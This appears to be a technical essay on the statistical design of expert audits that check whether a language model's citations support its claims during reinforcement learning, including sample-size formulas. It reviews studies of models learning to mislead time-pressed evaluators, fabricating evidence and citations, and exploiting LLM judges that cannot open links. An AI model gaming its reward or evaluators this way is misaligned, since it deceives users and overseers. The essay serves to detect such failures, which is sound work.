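# Statistical design of expert support audits during reinforcement-learning training

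## What does an expert support audit measure?

An expert support audit checks a language model's citations during training. Experts read the sources cited in a sample of the model's answers and judge whether those sources support the claims. The auditor compares their verdicts with those of ordinary raters, who spent a few minutes on each of the same answers. If raters accept many answers that the experts reject, and the difference grows during training, the model may be getting better at citing evidence that persuades people without getting better at citing evidence that supports its claims.

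### How a model trains on approval

A newly built language model only continues text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the usual way to turn it into a model that people want to use. Developers first train it on examples of good answers, so that it replies to questions. They then ask people to compare pairs of answers, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people prefer. The reward model gives each answer a single number, the reward score. In the last step, reinforcement learning, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. This loop repeats many times, and at intervals the developers save a copy of the model, called a checkpoint. An auditor can later use any checkpoint to generate fresh answers from the model as it was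 at that step.

The reward score is an odd sort of number. In the common Bradley–Terry form, the predicted chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)),

where r_A and r_B are the two scores. A lead of 2 points gives A an 88% chance. Only the difference counts, so adding 100 to every score would change nothing, and a score of 3.1 does not translate into any particular share of raters who would accept the answer.

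Developers have used reinforcement learning to train models to cite faithfully since WebGPT in 2021, according to *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026). DeepMind's GopherCite, from 2022, is a simpler example because each answer came with one verbatim quote. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, restricted the model's quotes to exact strings from the pages it had retrieved, so it could not invent one. Raters saw a question with two candidate answers and ticked up to two boxes for each. "Plausible" meant a reasonable, on-topic reply. "Supported" meant that the quote was enough to convince the rater that the whole answer was true. For a system of this kind, approval means that a rater ticks both boxes. Raters also chose the answer they preferred, under instructions to favour one with both boxes ticked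 over one without. Menick and colleagues trained the reward model on 33,242 rated pairs, with a side task of predicting whether raters would tick both boxes, and then used its score as the reward in reinforcement learning.

These raters saw the quote and the page title but no web address, and they were instructed not to search. The reward model, too, received the quote without the rest of the page. A word-perfect quote can still mislead if the next paragraph of the page retracts it, or if it comes from a study that others have failed to replicate, a case that Menick and colleagues raise.

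The time evaluators have also matters. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three minutes to judge answers about passages of about 5,000 tokens, more than most people can read in that time. The evaluators used all three minutes. After reinforcement learning, the model argued for its wrong answers more consistently, and evaluators found its fabricated evidence more convincing. One evaluator accepted a wrong answer because it cited statistics that the model had made up. An expert with the passage and no time limit can search for those statistics and find that they are missing.

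Studies disagree on whether people in general fall for bad citations. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) analysed votes by members of the public who compared answers from search-equipped models. Irrelevant citations were associated with winning votes almost as strongly as supporting ones were (coefficients of 0.273 and 0.285). That result is correlational, and a language model sorted the citations into relevant and irrelevant. In *SciArena* (2025), which used a similar platform for questions about scientific literature, irrelevant citations counted against an answer with users. Human judges in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) preferred fewer citations, and penalised answers whose inline citations did not match the reference list. Participants in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) trusted answers with random citations less than answers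 with valid ones. The effect of bad citations therefore seems to depend on who is rating and what they can see, which is a good reason for developers to measure it on the raters they use.

### Three measurements of one output

An auditor can record an output's reward score, whether a live rater approves it, and whether an expert verifies its support. Wen and colleagues make nearly the same division, among the training reward, the judgment of a person short of time, and the correctness that experts without a time limit would establish. Any two of these measurements can conflict, and the reasons differ from pair to pair.

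When the reward score is high but live raters disapprove, the reward model has mispredicted people's judgements. Optimising hard against the reward model tends to cause this. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes work by Gao, Schulman and Hilton in which training against an imperfect reward model eventually lowered performance as measured by a better one. Wen and colleagues regard this kind of error as the milder failure, since people can see that the outputs are bad and reject them.

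When raters approve an answer and experts find no support for it, the fault lies with human judgment under ordinary conditions. The usual safeguard, in which developers spot-check a few answers, then fails because the developers are also in a hurry.

The remaining comparison, between experts and the reward score, mixes the two failures together, though it is convenient because every output already has a score. Suppose an auditor picks a cut-off that 90% of outputs pass, while experts find support in 60% (the figures are invented). If live raters approve 62%, nearly all the excess comes from a fault in the reward model that raters do not share. If they approve 88%, people are accepting far more than the evidence warrants. The gap between experts and the reward score is 30 points in both cases, so an auditor also needs the live approval rate to tell whether anyone is being misled.

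Newer training methods make this more pressing, because their reward is often not a prediction of human approval. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, trained a model to write long cited reports by having another language model score each report against a list of written criteria, with additional rewards for format, searching and citations. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) gives the weights for a similar scheme: 0.5 for the criteria, 0.2 for format, 0.2 for citation quality and 0.1 for search. With those weights, a report can offset the loss of half its citation quality with a gain of 0.2 on the criteria. No live rater scores such reports, so an auditor who wants to know about approval has to recruit raters.

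### The two-by-two table

With approval and support both recorded as yes or no, every output falls into one of four cells.

| | Expert finds support | Expert finds no support |
|---|---|---|
| **Rater approves** | a | b |
| **Rater does not approve** | c | d |

Cell b holds the outputs that prompt the audit. Cell c is easy to forget, but it includes outputs like one from GopherCite. When asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, the model answered that they are the only fruit that do, and quoted a page saying so. Raters marked the answer supported, since the quote backs it, but not plausible, since it doesn't explain why the seeds are there.

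Write N for the total. The share approved is (a + b)/N and the share with expert-verified support is (a + c)/N. Subtract the second from the first, and a drops out:

approval-support gap = (b − c)/N.

The gap is therefore a net figure, in which each good answer that raters reject cancels one bad answer that they accept. Here are two invented sets of 1,000 outputs with the same gap.

| | Careless raters | Careful raters |
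|---|---|---|
| Approved, supported (a) | 500 | 680 |
| Approved, unsupported (b) | 200 | 20 |
| Not approved, supported (c) | 200 | 20 |
| Not approved, unsupported (d) | 100 | 280 |
| Share approved | 70% | 70% |
| Share supported | 70% | 70% |
| **Approval-support gap** | **0** | **0** |
| False approval share, b/(a + b) | 29% | 3% |
| Rater's false positive rate, b/(b + d) | 67% | 7% |

The gap can be zero even when more than a quarter of approved outputs lack adequate evidence, so an auditor should also report the last two rows. The false approval share is the probability that an approved output lacks adequate evidence. A user of approved answers would want to know this, and it also describes how much unsupported material the developer is rewarding. The false positive rate is the probability that a rater approves an unsupported output, so it measures how well raters detect inadequate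 evidence.

The gap between the approval rate and the support rate can fall during training even if raters get no better at catching unsupported answers. So can the false approval share, which is the fraction of approved outputs that are unsupported. Suppose raters approve 90% of supported outputs and 50% of unsupported ones. If the model supports 60% of its outputs, raters approve 74%, so the gap is 14 points and the false approval share is 27%. If the model improves until it supports 90%, the gap falls to minus 4 points and the false approval share to 6%, while the raters' false positive rate stays at 50%. A rise in the false positive rate is a more direct sign that unsupported answers have become harder to catch. But the unsupported answers at a late checkpoint may concern different questions from those at an early one, so Wen and colleagues computed the rate only on questions that the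 model got wrong both before and after training.

Two separate samples, one for raters and one for experts, are enough to estimate the gap, because it depends only on the two totals. Estimating the false approval share and the false positive rate requires both verdicts on the same outputs.

### What to fix before sampling

An audit can count whole answers or single claims. GopherCite gave one short answer with one quote, so the unit was obvious. A long report may contain dozens of claims with separate citations, and Miroyan and colleagues split such answers into claim–citation pairs before judging them. The choice of unit changes the figures a great deal. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of support, an answer with ten claims has only a 60% chance of being fully supported. The sensible unit is whatever the raters approve. If they approve whole answers, experts should check each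 claim and pass the answer only if every claim passes. If the auditor prefers to work claim by claim, the raters must judge single claims too, or the subtraction will compare rates for different units.

An audit also needs a rule for claims with no citation. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) examined Google's AI-written search summaries on medical questions and divided them into 24,060 statements. An automatic checker could score only 12,175 of these (50.6%) against a citation. Another 4,996 were factual statements with no citation, and the rest were mostly headings and conversational filler. The study left the uncited statements out of its support rate. Counting them as unsupported would have lowered that rate by nearly 30% of its value. For an audit of whether evidence supports claims, counting them as unsupported seems safer, because otherwise a model could improve its score by dropping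 its weakest citations.

The gap describes a defined population of outputs, those that a given checkpoint produces from a fixed list of prompts under fixed generation settings. In GopherCite's tests on short factual questions, raters ticked both boxes for 50% of answers when the model, before any reinforcement learning, gave its first attempt, and for 80% when the system generated 64 attempts and showed the one with the highest reward score. An auditor who changed the number of attempts between checkpoints would therefore see a jump in approval that was not caused by training. Approval can also shift if the rule on when the model may decline to answer changes, or if the search tool's results change, as they do from week to week unless the auditor stores them.

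Skipped items also change the population of questions being measured. Menick and colleagues began with 307 of these questions, but raters could skip them, and only 115 had a rating for every model compared. If raters tend to skip difficult questions, the remaining ones are easier than the original set. It would be better to record each skip as an outcome and report the number of skips.

An audit can tell experts to mark a claim fully supported only if the cited sources entirely support every aspect of it, as *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) told its annotators. It can also require them to read the cited passage in context. This instruction is stricter than GopherCite's, which asked raters whether the evidence was "sufficient to convince you that the whole answer is true". GopherCite's wording would not work for an audit, because evidence can convince an expert without supporting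 the answer, and the audit is meant to detect those cases.

When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page on the company's slogan. Raters marked the answer both plausible and supported, but an expert judging the page's meaning in context, rather than just its wording, would fail it. Support is also separate from truth, because a source can fully support a claim and still be wrong. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, raters found 59% of GopherCite's answers plausible and supported, but only 22% counted as true. GopherCite's raters were instructed to mark an answer unsupported if they happened to know it was false, which mixed the two properties. Experts know more than raters, so under that rule they would fail more answers for reasons unrelated to the citation, widening the gap between expert and rater verdicts. The form should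 therefore have a separate question about truth. Experts also make mistakes, so the columns of the two-by-two table record only their verdicts.

### Allowing for chance

Experts can check only a sample, and another sample would have given a somewhat different gap. A confidence interval indicates how much the result might vary between samples. Menick and colleagues reported their 80% as 80.0 ± 6.1, using the formula z√(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed share, n is the number of questions and z is a constant set by the confidence level. With p = 0.8, n = 115 and z = 1.645, the value for 90% confidence, the formula gives 0.061, or 6.1 percentage points. If someone drew many fresh samples and computed an interval from each, about 90% of the intervals would contain the true share. For 95% confidence, z is 1.96 and the same data give ± 7.3. The interval accounts only for sampling variation,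 so the same ratings would give the same interval even if half of them were wrong.

Often the auditor also wants to decide whether there is a gap. The significance level is the chance of reporting a gap when the true gap is zero. It is usually set at 5%, which roughly means reporting a gap whenever the 95% interval around the estimated gap excludes zero. Power is the chance of reporting a gap when the true gap is a given size. An audit might have 80% power against a gap of ten points and far less against a gap of three. A small audit that reports "no significant gap" may have had little chance of finding one, so its result is hard to interpret unless the auditor also states the minimum detectable gap, which is the smallest gap the audit had an 80% chance of detecting.

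## How large a gap should the audit be able to detect?

Experts must check far more outputs to detect a small gap than a large one, so the auditor needs some idea of how large these gaps get before choosing a sample size. If training typically opens a gap of 20 points, planning to detect a gap of 2 wastes expert labels. If the typical gap is 5 points, an audit designed to detect 20 would probably miss it.

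None of the studies described below measured the approval-support gap on cited answers at successive checkpoints, so there is little evidence for choosing how large a gap the audit should detect. Wen and colleagues came closest. They had people judge a model's outputs from before and after reinforcement learning, but they compared approval with correctness rather than support.

### Approval and correctness before and after training

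Wen and colleagues used two tasks. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. They trained this model once with a "task-specific" reward model, built from people's judgments of similar arguments, and once with a "general" reward model, built from votes on a public chatbot site. In the second task, a model wrote short programs and earned its reward by passing the two easiest tests supplied with each problem. Those tests simulated a hurried person's checks, since people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

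For each task, the team sampled 250 questions and showed evaluators the outputs from before and after training, without telling them which was which. Thirty-five freelancers had 3 minutes to judge each answer about a passage. Ten computer science and electronic engineering students had 10 minutes to judge each program and could run it. Evaluators rated their confidence that the output was correct. Only ratings above 50% counted as approval, so "not sure" didn't count.

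| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval (points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Change in outputs both wrong and approved (points, calculated) | +10.8 | +8.4 | +14.4 |

Correctness barely moved in any of the three settings, so nearly all of the rise in approval widened the gap between approval and correctness. The false positive rate rose by more, 24.1 points with the task-specific reward and 18.3 points in programming. But that rate is a share of wrong outputs only, so an auditor shouldn't use it as a target for the gap, which is a share of all outputs.

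The last row is not in the paper but follows from the two-by-two table, with "correct" in place of "supported". The error rate is (b + c)/N and the gap is (b − c)/N, so their sum is 2b/N. If correctness did not change, the gap rose by as much as approval did, and the share of outputs that were wrong but approved rose by half the sum of the changes in error rate and approval. With the task-specific reward, that is (15.6 + 6.0)/2 = 10.8 points. Approval rose by only 6.0 points because the share of outputs that were correct but rejected also rose, by 4.8 points. An auditor who tracked only the gap would have measured the 6.0-point rise, which is little more than half the increase in false approvals.

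The figures are also rather imprecise. The 250 questions were not a simple random sample. According to a footnote, the team had first concentrated on a different set of questions and later reweighted them. The two versions of the model were both right or both wrong, in balanced numbers, on 200 of the questions, and differed on the other 50, according to an appendix. Reweighting recovers figures for the full range of questions but usually widens the margin of error. Even without reweighting, the difference between two approval rates measured on 250 outputs each has a 95% margin of about ±9 points, if the samples are treated as independent. By this rough calculation, the 6.0-point rise could be due to chance. The false positive rates rest on only about 100 questions that both versions got wrong, which gives a margin of about ±13 points, so the true rise in programming could be as small as 5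 points or as large as 32. There is firmer evidence that something got worse than of how much it did, since between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting, made more errors on the trained model's outputs.

### The re-examination of the experiment

Another group later published a re-examination of the experiment's code. During reinforcement learning, the question-answering model received only the first 482 tokens of each story, about a tenth of the average length. The missing text usually contained the information needed to answer the question. Neither reward model was given any of the story. The question-answering model therefore usually couldn't find the right answer, and the reward models couldn't check its answers, so they could reward little besides persuasive wording. When the group reran the original code, the trained model picked the same letter, either A or B, about 98%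 of the time.

They then repaired the general-reward setting by giving both the model and the reward model the full story, switching to a language model that could fit it, and prompting that model to reason before answering. Accuracy then rose along with the reward. When they truncated the story again but kept the new model and prompt, accuracy was much lower, though it still didn't fall as the reward rose. The missing text therefore cannot fully explain the original result, and the choice of model or prompt must also have mattered.

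The group reran one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study, so we don't know whether people would also have approved more of the repaired model's wrong answers. In programming, truncation cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions, and the group said they would be somewhat surprised if such faults explained most of that effect.

The original team replied that truncation is common in popular training software, and that many companies without a leading laboratory's computing budget may have the same problem. They had deliberately withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long source. They maintained that the misleading behaviour was unintended, but accepted that people could debate where to draw that line.

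The reply is reasonable, but the original paper did not disclose the truncation. The re-examination does not dispute that human evaluators accepted more wrong answers from these particular trained models. It does undermine the inference that ordinary, well-built training would produce increases of the same size. For planning, 6 to 14 points is best read as the increase an auditor might see when the reward cannot check the source. That condition is not unusual, since GopherCite's reward model saw the quote but not the rest of the page.

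Another experiment by Wen and colleagues fits this reading. They trained models directly on correctness, which is possible only when the answers are already known. On 160 of the questions, approval then rose slightly or fell, and the false positive rate rose much less than before. A developer whose reward model reads the cited pages should probably expect a smaller gap than the table suggests, though nobody has measured how much smaller.

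### Evidence on citations themselves

Support is separate from correctness, so the figures above apply to it only loosely. Several studies look at citations directly, and although none gives a gap in percentage points, they help judge how likely a gap is.

A gap can open if raters reward citations without regard to what they support. This may have happened in the votes that Miroyan and colleagues analysed, where irrelevant citations were associated with winning almost as strongly as supporting ones. By their coefficients, a one-unit lead in either kind corresponds to about a 57% chance of winning an otherwise even contest. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant association with winning. A reward model trained on such votes could score irrelevant citations almost as highly as supporting ones. But this is a correlation from about 800 conversations, and answers with many citations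 may also differ in other ways that users like.

Researchers who rate scientific answers seem to behave differently. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* covers 12,249 of their comparisons. An answer that led by one standard deviation in number of citations was 3.5 points less likely to be chosen, while a similar lead in variety of sources was associated with a 1.8-point higher chance. In a second dataset, with only 169 comparisons, mismatches between the inline citations and the reference list were associated with a 10.1-point lower chance of being chosen. These are correlations too. The raters were experts in the field and could check the cited sources, which may be why they were harder to impress.

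The same work has a more worrying result for developers who use language models as judges. The experimenters damaged the reference list of one answer in a pair and measured how much this lowered four such judges' preference for that answer. Wrong publication years and scrambled titles lowered it by 6 to 20 points. Swapping the web addresses, so that titles led to the wrong pages, lowered it by only 2 to 4 points, and for two of the judges the drop was not statistically significant. The judges couldn't open the links. If they supplied the reward in training, a model would lose little reward by sending readers to pages unrelated to its claims.

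In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) studied what models do rather than what raters like, and registered his predictions before collecting data. He tested twelve openly available checkpoints, four from each of three model series: a base model, a version trained on example answers, a version then trained on preferences, and the final release. Each checkpoint answered 900 questions about law, science and medicine from memory, under four prompts. The questions asked for well-known works, obscure but real ones, or works that do not exist. Software looked up each citation in databases, and a language model with web search rechecked any the software couldn't confirm.

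On the questions about obscure works, the estimated share of answers containing a fabricated citation rose from 4.8% for base models to 56.7% for final releases. After Naboulsi added three more checkpoints, the rise was from 8.1% to 44.8%. Part of the rise is due to base models rarely citing anything. In one series, the base model gave a citation in 5% of its answers and the final release in 76%. Most of the increase happened before any training on preferences. Compared with the base models, the odds of fabrication were 10 times as high after training on example answers and 17 times as high after each of the two later stages. An audit of reinforcement learning should therefore take its baseline from the checkpoint where reinforcement learning begins. Using the base model as the baseline would wrongly attribute a large increase to reinforcement learning when most of it happened earlier.

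The choice of prompts also had a very large effect. Asking for at least two citations raised the fabrication rate in trained models from 34.2% to 73.7% but lowered it in base models from 9.0% to 0.8%. The two changes differed by 47.8 points, or 41.5 with the extra checkpoints. Length alone was not responsible, because a prompt that asked for a long answer without mentioning sources produced far less fabrication than the request for citations. An audit that uses only prompts demanding sources could find a much larger gap than one that follows the mix of questions users ask.

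Naboulsi also built a crude stand-in for a reward model. It scored answers only on surface features, such as the number of citations and how plausible they looked. It scored the final release's answer above the base model's in 86% of pairs, but in only 52% when both answers had the same number of citations, so it was rewarding quantity. This makes it plausible that a poorly designed reward would encourage fake citations, but the study never changed the reward given to any model. Trained models may instead be more likely to follow instructions, and so produce references because someone asked for them. His registered prediction that fabrication would rise most on obscure works also failed.

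These rates are of little use for estimating the size of an approval-support gap. They measure whether a cited work exists, and the checking model never flagged a real work cited for a claim the work doesn't support, which is the error an expert support audit is meant to find. One person supplied all the hand labels used to test the pipeline. A system that can quote only from pages it has retrieved would also have much less opportunity to invent references.

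### A gap at one checkpoint and growth during training

Suppose that raters approve 70% of outputs at the start of reinforcement learning and 79% at the end, while experts find support in 62% at the start and 63% at the end (all invented figures). The gap grows by 8 points, from 8 to 16. Reinforcement learning cannot have caused the first 8 points, which may come from lenient raters or from an expert rule stricter than the raters had in mind. If the raters' habits and the experts' rule stay the same, this kind of offset appears at both checkpoints and largely cancels when the starting gap is subtracted from the final one.

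The quantity to target depends on the decision. Someone deciding whether to release the model should care about the full 16-point gap, because users will be exposed to all of it. Someone deciding whether to change the reward should care about the growth in the gap. The increases in approval that Wen and colleagues reported are evidence about that growth, but they provide little evidence about how large a gap to expect at the first checkpoint.

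Growth in the gap from one checkpoint to another is harder to detect than a single gap, because it is the difference between two gaps, each with its own sampling error. If the samples are independent and equal in size, and variation is similar at both checkpoints, the margin of error on growth is about 1.4 times the margin on a single gap. To detect growth of 5 points with the same power as a single gap of 5 points, experts must check about twice as many outputs at each checkpoint. How quickly the gap grows affects when to audit, but not this calculation.

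Comparisons between different systems can't replace either measurement. An early example is *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023), which put 1,450 queries to each of four commercial products (Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat). On average, citations fully supported only 51.5% of sentences, and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to. Citation accuracy had a correlation of −0.96 with how useful people perceived the answers to be.

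That correlation comes from only four systems, though, so the usual approximate 95% interval runs from nearly −1 to just above zero. Liu and colleagues suggested that some products copied or closely paraphrased the pages they cited. Copied text is nearly always supported by its source, but it often has little to do with the question. Such a pattern can therefore arise without any product having learned to persuade its raters. It also doesn't predict what would happen to citations if a developer trained one of those products to be rated more useful.

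### Why 5 and 10 points

A gap of 10 points is a sensible target for routine audits. The three increases in approval that Wen and colleagues found average 9.9 points, so an audit with 80% power at 10 points would probably detect a failure of about that size. It would quite often miss one of 6 points.

A target of 5 points is just below the smallest of the three increases, which leaves some room in case better-built training produces a smaller gap, as the re-examination suggests. Lower targets soon become expensive because the number of labels grows with the inverse square of the target. A target of 5 points needs about four times as many labels as a target of 10, and 2.5 points needs about sixteen times as many as 10. Both 5 and 10 are judgments based on one disputed experiment and the price of expert time, so a developer with pilot data from its own model should prefer those data.

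Each target gap implies a minimum false approval share, b/(a + b), which describes what a user would experience. The gap divided by the approval rate is (b − c)/(a + b), and c can't be negative, so the false approval share is at least that large. If raters approve 80% of outputs, a gap of 5 points means that at least 1 in 16 approved outputs lacks support, and a gap of 10 points means at least 1 in 8. The true share will be higher if raters also reject some well-supported answers. A developer who would not accept 1 in 16 should choose a target below 5 points.

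The cost of a missed problem should move the target, and a simple calculation gives a sense of how far. Let g be the target gap. The labels cost k/g², where k depends on the price of each expert judgment. Suppose that a gap just too small to detect does harm worth h × g, where h covers the number of answers that users will read, the damage from each unsupported one, and the chance that such a gap exists. The total, k/g² + hg, is smallest when

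g³ = 2k/h.

The best target is therefore inversely proportional to the cube root of the harm a missed gap does. If 10 points suits a general assistant, 5 points suits one for which a missed gap does eight times as much harm, and the developer pays for four times as many labels. Doubling the harm lowers the target only to about 8 points. The calculation is crude because it assumes the audit catches every gap above the target and misses every gap below it, whereas the chance of detection rises gradually with the size of the gap. Harm may also grow faster than the gap. If users of a medical assistant stop checking sources once they trust it, the first few points of the gap could matter less than the next few.

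The target also depends on whether a later audit could catch a gap that this one misses. A gap missed halfway through training wastes some computing if a later audit finds it, but one missed at the last checkpoint reaches users. A developer with limited expert hours might therefore accept a 10-point target for the early audits, even for a medical assistant, and reserve the 5-point target for the checkpoint it intends to release.

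## How many outputs must experts check?

Experts need to check about 155 outputs to detect a gap of 10 points at one checkpoint, and about 469 to detect a gap of 5 points. To detect that the gap has grown by 5 points from one checkpoint to another, they need to check between 500 and 1,100 outputs at each. These figures assume a 5% significance level, 80% power and simple random sampling. They also depend on how often raters and experts disagree, which varies a lot between tasks.

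### A gap at one checkpoint

We can score each output as 1 if the rater approves it and the expert finds no support (cell b of the two-by-two table), −1 if the rater rejects it and the expert finds support (cell c), and 0 if the two agree. The average score, (b − c)/N, is the approval-support gap, so estimating the gap means estimating an average.

The precision of an average depends on the variance of the scores, which is the average squared score minus the square of the average score. Squaring turns both 1 and −1 into 1, so the average squared score is simply the share of outputs on which rater and expert disagree. Write q for this disagreement rate, g for the gap and n for the number of outputs that experts check. Then

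variance of one score = q − g²

standard error of the gap = √((q − g²)/n).

The standard error is the typical distance between the estimated gap and the true gap. With 20% disagreement, a gap of 10 points and 155 outputs, the standard error is 3.5 points.

McNemar's test is the standard test for paired yes-or-no judgments. It ignores the outputs on which rater and expert agree and compares b with c, the counts of the two kinds of disagreement. If there is no gap, each disagreement is equally likely to be of either kind. The test statistic is (b − c)/√(b + c), and the auditor reports a gap when it lies beyond ±1.96. With 155 outputs and 20% disagreement, there are 31 disagreements, so b and c must differ by at least 11 (for example, 21 against 10), which is an estimated gap of about 7 percentage points.

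If the true gap were also 7 points, the estimate would fall short of this threshold about half the time. For 80% power, the true gap has to be 0.84 standard errors above the threshold, because a normal distribution has 80% of its area above the point 0.84 standard errors below its centre. This gives

g = 1.96 √(q/n) + 0.84 √((q − g²)/n).

The first square root has no g² because the threshold assumes a gap of zero. Solving for n gives the sample size:

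n = ((1.96 √q + 0.84 √(q − g²)) / g)².

The manual entry for *power pairedproportions*, a command in the statistics package Stata, takes this formula from a 1987 paper by Connor. For two-sided tests, Stata refines the answer by iteration, which makes almost no difference here. The manual's example uses a survey of 433 men, in which 3.7% switched from voting Democrat to Republican between two elections and 12.5% switched the other way. Stata calculates that a new survey would need 162 men to detect a shift of that size, and the formula above gives the same number.

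The formula gives 155 outputs for a 10-point gap with 20% disagreement, and 469 for a 5-point gap with 15% disagreement. If disagreement stayed at 20%, halving the gap would roughly quadruple the number, to 626. The lower rate is reasonable if the raters wrongly reject the same share of outputs in both cases. Suppose they reject 5% of all outputs despite adequate support. With a 10-point gap, they also approve 15% without adequate support, so total disagreement is 20%. With a 5-point gap, they approve 10% without it, so the total is 15%.

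Real raters may disagree with experts much more often. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, evaluators misjudged correctness on 31% to 58% of outputs. At 40% disagreement, detecting a 10-point gap takes 312 outputs and detecting a 5-point gap takes 1,254. Running a pilot before fixing the budget is therefore worthwhile. If experts and raters disagree on 20% of outputs in a pilot of 100, the margin of error is about 8 points. A cautious auditor would then plan for 28% disagreement, which takes 218 outputs for a 10-point gap.

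The formula assumes that raters and experts judge the same outputs. Separate samples can also estimate the gap, but they need more labels. If raters approve 80% of outputs and experts find support in 70%, detecting the 10-point gap with separate samples takes about 290 outputs for the raters and another 290 for the experts. With shared outputs, an unlucky draw of difficult ones tends to lower both rates rather than just one, so much of the error cancels. In an example from Stata's manual with a difference of about 10 points and a sample of 100, power rises from 35% to 87% as the correlation between the two judgments increases from 0.2 to 0.8.

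Often the budget is set first, and the auditor must work out the smallest gap the audit can detect. This minimum detectable gap is about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 + 0.84). *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) used this multiple to report the smallest change in a model's behaviour that its tests could detect after fine-tuning. One test had 30 questions, each in six wordings, about whether a model would turn down resources it did not need. The minimum was about 3 points for a model that behaved well 95% of the time, and about 6.5 to 11 points for models that behaved well 63% to 85% of the time, because their answers varied more. For a test of 35 single questions about harmful requests, the minimum was 11 to 23 points. Such limits often go unreported. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for these calculations, cites a 2020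 finding that many standard language test sets were too small to detect the improvements that researchers claimed on them.

An auditor who considers a missed gap worse than a false alarm can choose higher power. For 90% power, Kaplan multiplies the minimum detectable change by 1.16. To keep the minimum detectable change the same, the auditor needs about a third more outputs, or 206 instead of 155.

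Some versions of McNemar's test need more data than others. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) compared five of them in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. Textbooks have traditionally recommended the exact conditional version for small samples, which computes the coin-toss probabilities directly. Its false alarm rate never exceeded 3.7%, well below the 5% allowed, and it had less power as a result. To detect a difference of 15 points, it needed about 113 pairs on average, against 103 for the ordinary version described above. The ordinary version exceeded the 5% limit in 29% of scenarios, but never by more than 0.4 points. A third version, called mid-p, counts only half the probability of the observed result. It never exceeded the limit and needed 104 pairs. The choice can matter in larger samples too. On data from 161 cancer patients,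 the ordinary version gave a p-value of 0.033 and the exact version 0.053, on opposite sides of the usual cut-off. An auditor can plan with Connor's formula and then test with mid-p, which needs few extra pairs.

SAS, another statistics package, also offers Miettinen's formula. Its documentation describes this formula as slightly more accurate but liable to underestimate the sample size, so Connor's is safer for planning.

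### Growth from one checkpoint to the next

Suppose the gap rises from 5 points to 10, with the disagreement rates used above. The variance of one score is then 0.15 − 0.05² = 0.1475 at the first checkpoint and 0.20 − 0.10² = 0.19 at the second. If the auditor draws separate prompts for each checkpoint, the errors in the two gaps are independent and their variances add up to 0.3375. To detect growth G with 80% power,

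n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.3375 / G².

For growth of 5 points, this gives 1,060 outputs per checkpoint, or 2,120 in total, compared with 469 for a single gap of 5 points. Growth requires more outputs because both gaps have sampling error and the auditor must sample two checkpoints.

If several later checkpoints are compared with the same baseline, labeling more outputs at the baseline can reduce the number needed at each later checkpoint. With 3,000 labeled outputs at the baseline, each later checkpoint needs about 705 instead of 1,060. Each would still need about 600 even if the baseline were known perfectly.

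Reusing prompts can save more. Some prompts invite unsupported answers that raters find hard to reject, perhaps because the relevant source is long or technical. If such prompts happen to be common in the first sample and rare in the second, the gap will appear to shrink when the model has not changed. When the auditor puts the same prompts to both checkpoints, they affect both gaps and largely cancel. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the general formula for comparing two models on the same questions. For an audit, the two models are two checkpoints and the score is the difference between the rater's verdict and the expert's. Write v₁ and v₂ for the variances at the two checkpoints and r for the correlation between their scores on the same prompt:

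n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (v₁ + v₂ − 2r√(v₁v₂)) / G².

If r is 0.5, the term in brackets falls from 0.3375 to 0.170, and the sample size falls to about 534 per checkpoint. Miller's worked example assumes the same correlation for a different kind of score, and finds that detecting a difference of 3 points takes 969 questions. He concludes that new tests of language models should contain at least 1,000 questions.

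A correlation of 0.5 may be optimistic, though. Miller divides the variance of a score into a part that comes from the choice of question and a part that comes from randomness in the model's answer. Only the first part can correlate between two models. In one of his examples, the chance of a correct answer varies evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, and the choice of question accounts for only a third of the variance. If the two models' chances of success have a correlation of 0.5, their single answers have a correlation of only 1/6. At r = 1/6, an audit would need about 880 outputs per checkpoint. Most of the noise in Kaplan's comparisons also came from the models' own randomness. Reusing prompts still helps whenever the correlation is positive, provided that the prompts stay out of training. But an auditor who plans for 534 outputs without a pilot may have less power than intended.

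Miller recommends sampling several answers per question to reduce the noise from random answers. In an example with 198 questions, sampling ten answers per question instead of one reduced the minimum detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. This makes sense when software grades the answers. When experts grade them, every extra answer requires another label, and it is usually better to use that label on a new prompt, which averages out variation between prompts as well as randomness in the answers. A second answer to an old prompt is worthwhile mainly when it cites the same sources, because an expert who has already read them can check it quickly. Miller also advises against making the model less random just to reduce noise. Doing so can increase the variation between questions, and it tests the model under settings that its users may never encounter.

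Wen and colleagues used 250 questions. With that many, the same assumptions give a minimum detectable growth of about 10 points with separate prompts and 7 points with shared prompts at a correlation of 0.5. But their evaluators made far more errors than assumed here. At the error rates they reported, the minimum rises to roughly 11 to 18 points, even for a simple random sample. A study of this size and difficulty that found no significant growth could easily have missed growth of 5 or even 10 points.

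### Claims that come in groups

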